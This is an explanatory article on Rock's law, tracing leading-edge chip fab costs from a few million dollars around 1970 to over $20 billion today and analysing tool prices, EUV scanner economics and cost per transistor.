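# Rock's Law: The Rising Cost of Chip Fabs and the Limits of Private Spending on Frontier AI

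## What a fab is and what Rock's law says

Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years. It is also called Moore's second law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, whose better-known first law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. For decades, chips became cheaper and more powerful while the factories that make them became enormously expensive. Since at least the 1970s, people in the industry have wondered whether only a few rich companies would eventually be able to pay for new factories, or whether none would. The companies that train the most capable AI models now face a similar question, because training costs have risen steeply from one generation to the next.

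### Making a chip

A chip factory, or fab (short for fabrication plant), turns blank silicon discs called wafers into electronic circuits. The basic element of a circuit is the transistor, a tiny electrical switch, and an advanced chip today holds billions of them. Machines build all the transistors on a wafer together, layer by layer, using a method similar to photographic printing.

Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, describes the cycle that builds each layer of a chip. One machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer and covers it with a light-sensitive coating. Another shines light through a mask to project a pattern onto the coating. Developing the coating opens windows in it, an etching machine cuts through the film at those windows, and the rest of the coating comes off. The cycle then repeats for the next layer, whose pattern must line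 up precisely with the one below. In the mid-1990s, a chip needed about 19 mask layers, and a wafer typically held 200 or more chips.

All this has to be done in air almost free of particles, since a speck of dust is bigger than the parts of a transistor. Fortune's *Intel's $10 Billion Gamble*, written around 2002, describes a cleanroom the size of three football fields that Intel was fitting out. Specialists in protective suits floated machines as big as ice resurfacers into it on a cushion of air. Even in a cleanroom, some chips on every wafer fail. The share that work is called the yield, and a fab with a poor yield spends the same money on fewer chips it can sell. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process in a week or a month.

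Chipmakers improve their manufacturing process in steps called process generations, or nodes, each of which mainly makes everything on the chip smaller. In *Keynote Transcript*, a talk to Intel's outside developers, Moore (1997) said that each generation usually shrinks the smallest feature to about 0.7 times its previous size. Area scales with the square of length, so the same circuit takes up about half the silicon (0.7² ≈ 0.49) and roughly twice as many fit on a wafer. Intel's Pentium processor went through four generations, from 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to 0.6, 0.35 and 0.25. Later generations are labelled in nanometres (thousandths of a micron), such as 130 nm, 7 nm and 2 nm. The recent labels are trade names more than measurements, and no particular part of a "2 nm" transistor is 2 nanometres long.

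The leading edge is the most advanced generation of chipmaking technology in volume production at a given time. For most of the industry's history, a new generation arrived about every three years. According to Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, once companies recognised this pattern, they began aiming for two years to get ahead of each other. They hurried, in Moore's account, because a chipmaker in effect sells real estate. The price of finished silicon had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre throughout Moore's career, so a company that fits fewer transistors on an acre has higher costs per transistor. Its chips are also slower, a combination Moore called "competitively catastrophic".

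That holds for processors and memory, where buyers want the most computing for their money, but much less for chips that run traffic signals or car brakes, because those chips gain little from smaller transistors. Schaller wrote that state-of-the-art fabs become obsolete in three to five years, but obsolete here means no longer state of the art. Many of these plants keep making simpler chips for years, on equipment their owners have already paid for. Rock's law applies only to the newest plants, and a company can stay in the chip business for a long time without ever building one.

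### The two laws

Intel's *Press Kit* describes Moore's law as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip "will double every two years with minimal rise in cost". In 1965, Moore first predicted that the number would double every year for a decade; the two-year figure dates from 1975.

Rock's law has the same mathematical form with a slower clock. If a leading-edge fab costs C0 today, then after t years a new one costs

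C(t) = C0 × 2^(t/4)

A fab's cost doubles every four years under Rock's law, which is growth of about 19% a year. The cost rises about 5.7-fold in a decade, 32-fold in two decades and just over a thousandfold in four. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years, or grows about 41% a year. If both laws hold, transistors per chip quadruple in the time the fab's cost doubles, so the cost grows only as the square root of the number of transistors per chip. A more expensive fab therefore need not make computing more expensive. *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (TechInsights, 2003) used this kind of accounting to argue that the cost per transistor had fallen.

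The formula doesn't specify the size of the fab or whether to adjust for inflation. A bigger fab costs more, so a fair comparison holds capacity fixed, as Moore did by always pricing a plant for 5,000 wafer starts a week. If prices in general rise 3% a year, a cost that doubles every four years in ordinary dollars takes nearly five years to double in real terms. A variant in course notes from Northern Illinois University applies the four-year doubling to the cost of chipmaking equipment rather than the whole plant.

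### Who said it first

The investor Arthur Rock helped the engineers who walked out on the transistor pioneer William Shockley in the late 1950s, and a decade later helped some of them set up Intel, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Rock also sat on Intel's board. These connections make it plausible to attribute Rock's law to him, but there is little documentary evidence for the attribution.

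The worry about cost is older than the name. Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder, wrote in 1977 that economics was more likely than physics to limit further miniaturisation. In 1987 the consultancy VLSI Research linked the cost of fabs to Moore's law, reporting that this cost had grown 1.7-fold for every doubling of transistors over the previous ten years. Moore (1995), in the February talk *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, called the rising cost of equipment "another exponential" and plotted the cost of a whole plant beside it. He did not call this trend a law, and he mentioned neither Rock nor a four-year doubling. Soon afterwards, Philip Ross used the phrase "Moore's Second Law" as the title of an article in *Forbes*. Schaller, who took the phrase from Ross, dates the article to March 1995, but 1996 looks more likely because the article quotes a forecast that Moore's law would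 end "in seven years", with 2003 as the earliest date.

Schaller does not mention Rock either, and gives no fixed doubling time. In that account, the cost of a fab took six years to double between 1984 and 1990. Over the longer run, it rose from $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995, doubling about every 4.3 years, which is closer to Rock's law.

Accounts that credit Rock disagree about the date by about thirty years. The economics blog Conversable Economist says Moore stated the law around 1965, at about the same time as his first law, and attributed it to Rock as an Intel board member, but Intel did not exist until 1968. The IET puts Rock's observation in the late 1990s, by which time Moore, Ross and Schaller had all published on the subject. Rock may well have made the remark in conversation or at a board meeting. On the written evidence, VLSI Research had described the trend by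 1987, eight years before Moore's talk. Ross's article supplied the earlier of the two names, and the four-year figure appears to be a later simplification.

The IET page also repeats an error. It says the cost of fitting out a fab rose from $12,000 in the late 1960s to $12 million in the late 1990s. Both numbers match Moore's 1995 talk, but there they are prices for a single piece of equipment. He gave about $12,000 for a lithography machine or a bank of furnaces in 1968, and $12 million for a production tool "in a couple of years". In the same talk, Moore put the cost of fabs then under construction at more than $2 billion. He recalled in 1997 that Intel's first $3 million had paid for its development and manufacturing facilities, the equipment in them and its first products. The tool prices also do not fit Rock's law. A thousandfold rise in about thirty years is a doubling every three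 years, whereas at one doubling every four years the price of the $12,000 machine would have reached only about $2 million.

### Four terms from investment

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last, such as buildings and machines. A chipmaker that buys a $12 million tool has $12 million of capex that year, while its spending on chemicals and electricity is an operating cost. Capex divided by revenue is capital intensity. It is typically 30–50% for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, according to a 2025 article by Brian Albrecht and colleagues that the Conversable Economist summarises.

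Depreciation spreads that spending over the asset's useful life. If the $12 million tool will be at the leading edge for four years, the accounts show a cost of $3 million a year, even though the company paid the full amount at the start. The faster a fab becomes obsolete, the more the company must earn from its chips each year to recover what it spent.

A sunk cost is money that the owner cannot get back by leaving the business. If a $12 million tool would fetch $3 million second-hand, the other $9 million is sunk. Sunk costs change how companies behave in a slump. Suppose a memory chip costs $10 to make, of which $6 is for the plant and its permanent staff and $4 is for materials and power, and the market price drops to $5. The company loses $5 on each chip it sells, but if it stopped production it would still have to pay the $6, so it keeps going. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a September 1997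 interview in *Scientific American*, Gibbs asked about shrinking margins, and Moore described this choice. Memory prices had fallen 80% in a year, and the industry usually kept its plants running, took whatever price it could get and waited for demand to recover.

Minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a producer's unit costs are competitive. If keeping a process up to date costs $1 billion a year regardless of how many wafers are made, that would add about $3,850 to the cost of each wafer at 5,000 wafer starts a week. At 10,000 it would add half as much, and at 50,000 only $385, after which further growth would save little. A small producer in this example could not match the large one's prices, however well it ran its plant. Moore said in 1997 that Intel considered 5,000 a week "a very small facility" and would typically build one twice that size, though he gave no such cost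 curve.

### Fewer firms, or no next fab

Rising costs can drive competitors out of an industry for decades without stopping its progress. They can also stop progress, and people often confuse the two effects.

If fab costs grow faster than revenue, the number of leading-edge chipmakers shrinks long before progress has to slow. Let R be the yearly revenue of all leading-edge chipmakers, s the share of it they can put into new fabs, and F what one company must spend each year to keep up. The market can then support about sR/F companies. Suppose that number is ten and s stays constant. If F grows at the 19% of Rock's law and revenue grows equally fast, the market can still support ten. Moore put the semiconductor industry's growth at about that rate, 20% a year, over the three decades to 1997. If revenue grows at only 10%, the market can support seven companies after four years, five after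 eight and two after twenty. The remaining companies still deliver each new generation on schedule. After about thirty years the number falls below one. Even a monopolist with the whole market's revenue could not then afford the next fab on time, and progress has to slow down or stop.

Moore addressed both narrowing and halting in his remarks to Gibbs. People had once feared that only a couple of companies would be able to build a billion-dollar factory. "Heck, now we all build them," Moore said. On halting, he added that there seemed to be no shortage of capital that would impose a limit.

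Progress can also stop when investors still have the money but the next step is no longer worth its price. Schaller quotes Dan Hutcheson of VLSI Research, who expected the price per transistor to bottom out between 2003 and 2005, with "no economic point" in shrinking transistors after that. A spending ceiling is therefore the level beyond which private investors cannot or will not fund the next step.

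Such a ceiling can apply to a firm, an industry or the whole economy, and the ways around it differ for each. A firm that cannot raise the money for a fab can share one with another firm. In 1996, for example, IBM was sharing with Toshiba, and Motorola with Siemens. A firm can also give up manufacturing and become a fabless company, which designs chips and pays a foundry such as TSMC to make them. The foundry pools orders from many designers, giving it a scale that few of them could reach alone.

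The industry's total spending on fabs is limited by what all its customers together will pay for chips. Mergers and joint ventures do not raise that limit. Outside funding can, and Schaller noted state-organised consortia in Korea and Singapore, but it requires someone other than chip buyers to want the fab.

The last limit is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. No industry can outgrow it. Moore illustrated this in 1995 by extending the chip industry's growth curve until it matched the size of the world economy around the middle of this century. Subsidies can't get around this limit because they come out of the same total.

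## How the cost of a leading-edge fab rose from millions to over $20 billion

A chip fab cost about $4 million around 1970. In November 2026, TSMC applied for tax relief on a $22.6 billion plant in Texas. That is about a 5,650-fold increase in 56 years, or an average of one doubling every 4.5 years, close to the four years in Rock's law. The rise was very uneven, however. Costs probably doubled faster than every four years until the mid-1990s, then took about 15 years to double once. Since 2010 they have doubled roughly every six years.

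### Prices from the first fabs to 2015

The $4 million figure comes from Brian Potter of the newsletter *Construction Physics*, in an article that Nenni reposted as *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*. Potter gives it as a rough, order-of-magnitude cost for a fab in the late 1960s and early 1970s, equal to about $31 million in 2024 dollars. It is consistent with Moore's recollection that $3 million paid for both Intel's first plant and its first products. Schaller gives a higher figure, $14 million for a fab as early as 1966, but he and Potter may have had plants of very different sizes in mind.

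The evidence for the next two decades consists mostly of growth rates. If transistors doubled every two years, VLSI Research's 1987 estimate implies that the cost of a fab doubled about every 2.6 years. Schaller's figure is much slower, with the cost doubling between 1984 and 1990. The two periods overlap by only about three years, so both could be right if the rise slowed in the late 1980s.

The best single price for a fab is Moore's 1995 figure of more than $2 billion, because it applies to a fixed capacity of 5,000 wafers a week. Moore used the rising price of tools and the growing number of layers on a chip to estimate what a "reasonably balanced" plant of that size would cost in each process generation. Plants for the 0.25-micron generation were already being built, and he expected construction of a $3 billion plant to start no later than 1998. These were a buyer's estimates for unfinished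 plants, and Schaller's figure for 1995 is only $1.5 billion.

MIT Technology Review's *The High Cost of Upholding Moore's Law* (2010) put the cost of a new leading-edge fab at roughly $2 billion in 1999 and $3 billion to $5 billion in 2010. In 2015, Samsung announced a $14 billion plant in South Korea, nearly three times the top of the 2010 range, to open in 2017 and make both memory and processors. But a single very large project is weak evidence for the cost of a typical fab, and the next big announcement was for a cheaper one.

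### TSMC in Arizona and Texas

In 2020, TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for a fab it priced at $12 billion. By April 2024 the plan had grown to three fabs for $65 billion, according to TSMC, or about $22 billion each. The article reposted by Nenni lists projected costs for other American fabs of the time, with two Intel fabs in Arizona at $15 billion each and a Samsung fab in Taylor, Texas, at $25 billion.

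After 2024, the cost of each Arizona fab is harder to work out from the total. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) reports that TSMC added $100 billion to the plan in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The total is now $265 billion. Before the July addition, the plan covered six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. A packaging plant connects and encloses finished chips, so it isn't a fab in the sense of Rock's law. Dividing the $165 billion planned by then among the six fabs gives $27.5 billion each, which is too high because the $165 billion also covers the other facilities on the site.

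The latest $100 billion is also hard to convert into a cost per fab. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) describes it as four more fabs for 2-nanometre or more advanced chips, which would make them $25 billion each. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that same day, an analyst asked about the new investment. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, first answered "Many", then said "probably additional four or more", and he confirmed that the count combined chipmaking and packaging.

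So $25 billion could be too low or too high. If one of four plants is a packaging plant that costs less than a fab, the other three average between $25 billion and $33 billion. If TSMC builds five or six plants with the money, the average falls to $20 billion or less.

At a groundbreaking on 4 December 2026, Wei mentioned a $100 billion investment, and President Trump added it to the $265 billion total to reach $365 billion. TSMC then explained that this was the same $100 billion it had announced in July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official stood by the higher number. TSMC's total of $265 billion is the better figure because the higher one counts the July announcement twice.

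Most of the $265 billion is planned spending. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that only the first fab was producing chips as of July 2026. The second was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of the year and the third in September 2027, while the site for the fourth was being prepared. Wei told analysts that the schedule for the newest $100 billion would depend on the market.

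In its Texas application, TSMC budgets $14 billion of the $22.6 billion total for tools and equipment, most of it for 2030 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). That is 62% of the total, so an Arizona fab still waiting for its tools has probably spent less than half of its budget.

The application may also cover more than one fab. *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026) calls the project a plant, but *22,6 milliárd dolláros gyárat tervez a TSMC Texasban* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) describes a site for one or more fabs. TSMC has not made a final decision to build there. Still, $22.6 billion is close to the average for the first three Arizona fabs and is a reasonable price for a leading-edge fab in the United States today.

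| Year | Cost per fab | Capacity | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | $14 million | not stated | looking back | Schaller |
| about 1970 | $4 million | not stated | looking back | Potter, reposted by Nenni |
| 1995 | over $2 billion | 5,000 wafers a week | under construction | Moore |
| 1999 | about $2 billion | not stated | looking back | MIT Technology Review |
| 2010 | $3–5 billion | not stated | price of a new fab | MIT Technology Review |
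| 2015 | $14 billion | not stated | announced | Samsung |
| 2020 | $12 billion | not stated | announced | TSMC |
| 2024 | about $22 billion | not stated | announced, average of three | TSMC |
| 2026 | about $25 billion | not stated | announced, may include packaging | Arizona Commerce Authority |
| 2026 | $22.6 billion | not stated | proposed, may be several fabs | Downing |

### Testing the four-year doubling

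If the cost of a fab rises from C1 to C2 in t years, its average doubling time is

T = t / log2(C2/C1)

Between 1995 and 2026, for example, the cost rose 11.3-fold, from $2 billion to $22.6 billion. That is 3.5 doublings in 31 years, or one every 8.9 years. The table below repeats the calculation for other periods, taking $4 billion as the middle of the 2010 range. The last column uses prices in 2024 dollars, based on Potter's conversion for 1970 and US consumer prices for the later years. In 2024 dollars, Moore's $2 billion is about $4.1 billion and the Texas plant's cost is about $21 billion.

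| Period | Cost at start and end | Doubling time, ordinary dollars | Doubling time, 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1995 | $4 million to $2 billion | 2.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 1995–2010 | $2 billion to $4 billion | 15 years | about 31 years |
| 2010–2026 | $4 billion to $22.6 billion | 6.4 years | about 8 years |
| 1995–2026 | $2 billion to $22.6 billion | 8.9 years | about 13 years |
| 1970–2026 | $4 million to $22.6 billion | 4.5 years | about 6 years |

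In every period since 1995, the cost of a fab has taken much longer to double than the four years Rock's Law predicts. Inflation makes the law look more accurate than it is, because it accounts for about three of the twelve and a half doublings since 1970. In constant dollars, the cost has doubled about every six years.

The half-year difference between doubling every 4 years and every 4.5 years compounds over decades. If the cost of a fab had doubled every four years from $4 million in 1970, it would be about $65 billion in 2026, nearly three times the price of the Texas plant. Starting from Moore's $2 billion in 1995, Rock's law would give about $430 billion for one fab in 2026, more than one and a half times what TSMC plans to spend on its entire Arizona campus.

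The doubling time before 1995 depends heavily on the starting price. If we start with Schaller's $14 million in 1966 instead of Potter's $4 million in 1970, the cost doubled every 4.0 years up to 1995, which matches Rock's law, and every 5.6 years up to 2026. So it's unclear whether early fab costs rose faster than Rock's law predicts or just matched it. VLSI Research's growth rate suggests they rose faster, at least for the decade to 1987.

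The evidence for a slowdown after 1995 is much stronger. If costs had doubled every four years since then to reach $22.6 billion, a fab in 1995 would have cost only about $105 million. Moore's figure is about twenty times that, and Schaller's is about fourteen times. The choice of recent price also has little effect on the doubling time, which is 9.3 years using $20 billion and 8.5 years using $25 billion.

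### The plateau of the late 1990s

Philip Ross, whose *Forbes* article had supplied the name "Moore's Second Law", argued in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2003 that fab costs had risen more slowly than the law predicted and had levelled off in the late 1990s.

The 1999 price from MIT Technology Review, roughly $2 billion, supports Ross. Moore had given about the same price in 1995 for plants then under construction, and Rock's law would have doubled it to $4 billion by 1999. Both figures are rounded, which could hide a rise of 20% or 30% but not a doubling. A price that stayed flat over those four years would have fallen by about 8% after inflation.

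A few $3 billion plants of the kind Moore predicted could still have been under construction in 1999, when the going price was $2 billion. Moore's date of 1998 was for the start of construction, and a plant begun that year might not have opened until 2000.

Costs did not catch up in the following decade. If they had resumed doubling every four years after 1999, a new fab would have cost about $13 billion in 2010. The actual price was $3 billion to $5 billion, or 1.5 to 2.5 times the 1995 cost. The plateau Ross noticed was the start of a period of slower growth that lasted until about 2010.

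The faster rise since 2010 is less certain than the slow growth before it, because the estimate compares a general price for 2010 with announced costs for particular projects, nearly all in the United States and most unfinished. The doubling time since 2010 is 5.5 years if calculated from the low end of that year's price range and 7.3 years from the high end. If the Texas site holds two fabs, each would cost $11.3 billion, and the doubling time from the middle of the range would be about 11 years.

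### Why the prices are hard to compare

Fabs may cost more partly because they are larger. Moore's plant started 5,000 wafers a week, or about 22,000 a month. TSMC describes the output of its Arizona campus only as "tens of thousands" of wafers a month, which is too vague to calculate what a fab of Moore's size would cost there.

Wafers have grown too. Moore pointed out that they went from two inches across in 1968 to eight inches in 1995, which gave them sixteen times the area. Tools handled about as many wafers an hour as before, so they processed far more silicon. Leading-edge fabs now use twelve-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of eight-inch ones.

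The effect on the series could be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the fabs of 1970, 1995 and 2026 all started the same number of wafers a week, and that the 1970 fab used two-inch wafers. Cost per unit of silicon area would then have risen about 31-fold from 1970 to 1995, doubling every five years, while the cost of the whole fab rose 500-fold. From 1995 to 2026, cost per unit of area would have risen fivefold, doubling about every 13 years. On this measure, costs rose more slowly than Rock's law predicts in both periods.

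Prices also differ in what they include. Downing notes that the Texas plan has its own mask shop. In its accounts, TSMC budgets for mask making separately from its advanced processes. A chipmaker that already has a mask shop nearby could report a lower price for an otherwise identical fab.

Location also affects the cost of a fab, though it is hard to say by how much. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. Those figures include the cost of starting up and running the plants, so they can't be converted into a premium for building in Arizona. They do suggest that the prices of TSMC's American fabs overstate what it pays in Taiwan, where it is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants over the next several years. On the other hand, Samsung's 2015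 plant in South Korea had a higher stated cost than TSMC's first plan for Arizona.

All the recent prices are before subsidies. When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, it called supportive American investment policies "crucial to the success of this project". According to DIGITIMES, its then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2024 that the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, had given the company the opportunity to invest on this scale. *台積電擬砸226億美元 德州再建2奈米廠* (羅, 2026) reports that TSMC has applied to a Texas programme that offers up to ten years of relief from school property taxes. Such aid leaves the full cost of a fab unchanged but reduces the amount its owner has to find, which is the relevant figure for whether a company can afford the next fab.

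A chipmaker can also add advanced capacity without building a new fab. TSMC, for example, is converting some of its 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips. A company that already owned a suitable building but had to buy every tool new could still save much of the $8.6 billion budgeted for costs other than tools in the Texas plan. The price of a new fab on empty land is therefore closer to an upper limit on the cost of staying at the leading edge than to what every chipmaker pays at every generation.

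## Why each generation of fab costs more while transistors got cheaper

Production tools account for most of the cost of a new fab. Quartz (2026) puts the building at 20% to 30% of the total, which leaves 70% to 80% for tools. Tools would make up a smaller share, 62%, of the cost of the plant that TSMC has proposed for Texas but not yet decided to build.

The building itself is mostly air handling and plumbing. Air conditioning, exhaust systems and ultra-pure water account for nearly two-thirds of its cost, compared with less than 20% for such services in a single-family house. Much of this equipment keeps the cleanroom clean, so the cost of the cleanroom overlaps with the cost of utilities. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, three of a typical fab's four levels support the cleanroom. Applied to a $20 billion fab, the shares from Quartz give:

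| Part of the fab | Share of cost | Cost in a $20 billion fab |
|---|---|---|
| Production tools | 70–80% | $14–16 billion |
| Air, exhaust and water systems, including the cleanroom's | 13–20% | $2.7–4 billion |
| Structure and the rest of the building | 7–10% | $1.3–2 billion |

Intel counts about 1,200 production tools in a typical $10 billion fab. These tools account for 70% to 80% of the fab's cost, or about $6 million each on average, but the most expensive cost far more.

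### How many tools a fab needs

A fab needs enough tools of each kind to handle every wafer as many times as the process requires. A pass is one trip of a wafer through a tool. For any kind of tool,

tools needed = (wafer starts × passes per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × hours in use)

cost = tools needed × price per tool

Wafer starts and hours must cover the same period, such as a month.

The most expensive tool is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which uses light of very short wavelength to project the finest patterns onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. In 2024, ASML sold 42 standard EUV scanners for €7.86 billion, an average of €187 million each, according to Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* shows that it sold 44 in 2025 for €2.6 billion more in total, which raises the average to about €238 million. heise online's *Lithography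 systems* gives a price range of €170 million to €200 million, closer to the 2024 average.

Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month and each wafer needs 20 EUV passes. The current standard scanner handles up to 220 wafers an hour. If it runs for 90% of the 730 hours in a month, or 657 hours, the fab needs

(50,000 × 20) ÷ (220 × 657) = 6.9

or seven scanners, for about €1.7 billion ($1.9 billion). That is probably too low, because the rated speed assumes a particular dose of light and some layers need more. At half the rated speed, the fab would need 14 scanners, for €3.3 billion. Even then, EUV scanners would be a minority of the tool budget. The machines that lay down films and etch them take 40% to 50% of equipment spending, according to Quartz.

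The formula also shows why Moore was worried in 1995. The price of a tool had risen about a thousandfold since 1968, to $12 million, but tools processed hardly any more wafers per hour. Each wafer had sixteen times the area, so the tools needed to process a given area of silicon per hour cost about 62 times as much (1,000 ÷ 16).

EUV scanners have become faster and more expensive. ASML's management says in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* that its standard machines went from 160 to 220 wafers an hour, with a matching rise in price. That is 38% faster, while the average price rose 27% between 2024 and 2025, when ASML was selling both the older and newer models. A chipmaker therefore needs fewer of the new scanners but saves much less than the extra speed would suggest.

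ASML calls this value-based pricing. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (2026) describes talk of further increases, with ASML also charging for improvements that customers used to get free, such as sharper images. TSMC reportedly objects, but it has no other supplier, and ASML already has orders for nearly all the standard EUV scanners it can build in 2027. ASML's gross margin was 52.8% in 2025. Part of the rising cost of a fab is therefore a monopoly supplier's profit, and the rest comes from the difficulty of making smaller features.

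### Smaller features need more passes

The number of passes has also grown. Early integrated circuits needed five to ten masks and dozens of process steps, according to the Potter article that Nenni reposted, while a leading-edge chip today might need 80 or more masks and thousands of steps. Schaller put the mid-1990s figure at about 19 masks. If nothing else had changed, going from 19 masks to 80 would have required about four times as many lithography tools to process the same number of wafers.

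More transistors need more wiring, and wires that cross have to run on separate levels. Intel's current process has 15 levels of metal, Potter writes. To print lines closer together than a scanner can in one pass, a chipmaker splits the pattern across two or more masks and prints them in turn, which is called multi-patterning. Each extra mask adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, so the fab needs more tools for those steps. A wafer may now go through 200 or more cleanings.

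Better optics can remove some of these passes. The width of the finest line a scanner can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Standard, or low-NA, EUV scanners have an NA of 0.33 and can print features as small as 13 nanometres. ASML's new high-NA scanners have an NA of 0.55 and can print features as small as 8 nanometres, so they can print in one pass some patterns that take a standard scanner two or more.

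Tom's Hardware puts the price of a high-NA scanner at more than €350 million. van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, reports a speed of 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives 175, at a stated dose of light. Dividing price by speed shows what a chipmaker pays for the capacity to do one pass an hour:

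| Scanner | Price | Wafers per hour | Price per hourly pass | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | €238 million | 220 | €1.1 million | 1.0 |
| High-NA, speed in acceptance tests | €350 million | 135 | €2.6 million | 2.4 |
| High-NA, higher quoted speed | €350 million | 175 | €2.0 million | 1.8 |

At the tested speed, the scanner cost of one high-NA pass equals that of 2.4 standard passes, so using the new machine costs more if it replaces two passes and less if it replaces three. The true break-even is below 2.4 passes, because each standard pass removed also saves a mask, a coating and an etch. The machine's price is also uncertain. ASML's accounts imply only about €290 million for each of the four high-NA scanners it sold in 2025, which would lower the ratio to 2.0.

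Chipmakers disagree about this trade-off. Intel already uses high-NA scanners in volume production for some layers of one of its processors, according to an ASML press release (2026). Samsung plans to start in 2028 and TSMC in 2030, according to 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026). TSMC had long said the productivity gain did not justify the price. By September 2026, only ten high-NA systems were running, at four customers, and Huang's *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (2026) argued that adoption now depended less on the optics than on whether chipmakers could justify the cost.

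The chipmakers and ASML also plan to switch to larger masks. With today's six-inch masks, a high-NA scanner exposes only half the usual area at a time, so the largest chips need two exposures stitched together. ASML expects the larger masks to raise the scanner's speed by 40%, which would cut the ratio from 2.4 to about 1.7. TSMC aims to have the larger masks in production by 2033.

More passes and more expensive tools have together raised the cost of a fixed amount of capacity. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5, TSMC's 5-nanometre generation. It puts the same capacity at $28 billion to $30 billion for N2, the 2-nanometre generation, and for its successor, A16. Bigger fabs cannot explain this increase, because the number of wafers is the same. N5 entered volume production in 2020 and N2 in late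 2025, so the cost was doubling about every six or seven years, close to the rate for whole fabs since 2010.

A chipmaker can usually limit the increase by reusing old tools for the new process, but converting an existing fab this way saves less than it used to. Bajarin writes that 60% to 70% of equipment was reusable at the last major transition, and that this share is falling sharply at the newest generations. These generations use a new transistor, whose controlling electrode surrounds the channel on all sides, and A16 also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

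### Dividing the cost by the number of transistors

To show that more expensive fabs were still making cheaper transistors, the TechInsights paper of about 2003, by Dan Hutcheson, took the depreciation of an average fab and divided it in turn by wafers, by silicon area and by transistors. In symbols,

depreciation per transistor = K ÷ (L × W × A × D × Y)

where K is the cost of the fab, L its life in years, W the wafers it makes in a year, A the area of a wafer, D the number of transistors per unit of area and Y the yield. If a new generation raises the depreciation per unit of area by 40% but doubles the density, each transistor carries 30% less depreciation (1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7).

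The table applies the same steps to Moore's $2 billion plant of 1995 and to Bajarin's estimate for N2, using $29 billion, the middle of its range. It assumes that both fabs run full and last five years.

| | Moore's plant, 1995 | N2 capacity, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion | $29 billion | 14.5-fold |
| Wafers per year | 260,000 (eight-inch) | 600,000 (twelve-inch) | 2.3-fold |
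| Depreciation per wafer | $1,540 | $9,670 | 6.3-fold |
| Depreciation per square centimetre | $4.90 | $13.70 | 2.8-fold |

Higher output and larger wafers offset most of the increase, even before counting gains in density. About thirteen process generations separate the 0.25-micron plants of Moore's talk from N2. If each had doubled the density, as Moore's 0.7 rule implies, a square centimetre would now hold about 8,000 times as many transistors. Recent generations have fallen short of doubling, but an average gain of 1.7 times would still have raised density nearly a thousandfold. At that rate, depreciation per transistor would have fallen about 350-fold, if yields were similar, while the price of the capacity rose 14.5-fold.

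This also explains how the industry survived the rise in tool prices before 1995. Features shrank from 10 microns in 1968 to 0.25 microns in the plants under construction in 1995, so about 1,600 times as many transistors could fit in the same area. Tool cost per unit of area rose 62-fold, so the cost of each pass fell about 26-fold per transistor. Wafers needed two to four times as many passes by then, so the total tool cost per transistor fell roughly 7- to 13-fold.

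The total cost of a transistor fell much more. Moore put the drop at about ten million-fold, comparing a memory chip of 1995 with a single transistor sold in 1960. Most of that drop cannot have come from cheaper lithography. The 1960 transistor needed its own package and connecting wires, while the more than four million transistors on the memory chip shared one package and were already wired together.

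### Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

Hutcheson defended Moore's law for more than 40 years, but in October 2025 he pronounced it dead as a way of cutting costs. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) wrote that the cost of a wafer per unit of area is now rising faster than density because the manufacturing process has become so complex. In the example above, if the cost per unit of area rose by 40% and density by only 20%, each transistor would cost 17% more.

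Bajarin's cost model also shows a rise in the cost of making a billion transistors on a large AI chip, from about $5.40 at N5 to about $11 at A16. In the model, the cost per transistor was nearly flat for several generations before rising at N2. The model is proprietary and combines many estimates. Bajarin is more confident that costs are rising than he is in the exact figures, and his range for A16 runs from the high single digits to the low teens in dollars.

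The capital figures alone do not easily account for a doubling in the cost per transistor. The capital cost of a given capacity rose about 1.8-fold between N5 and A16. Even if all the other costs of making a wafer had risen as fast, the cost per transistor would have doubled only if each wafer had about a tenth fewer working transistors, yet A16 packs them more densely than N5.

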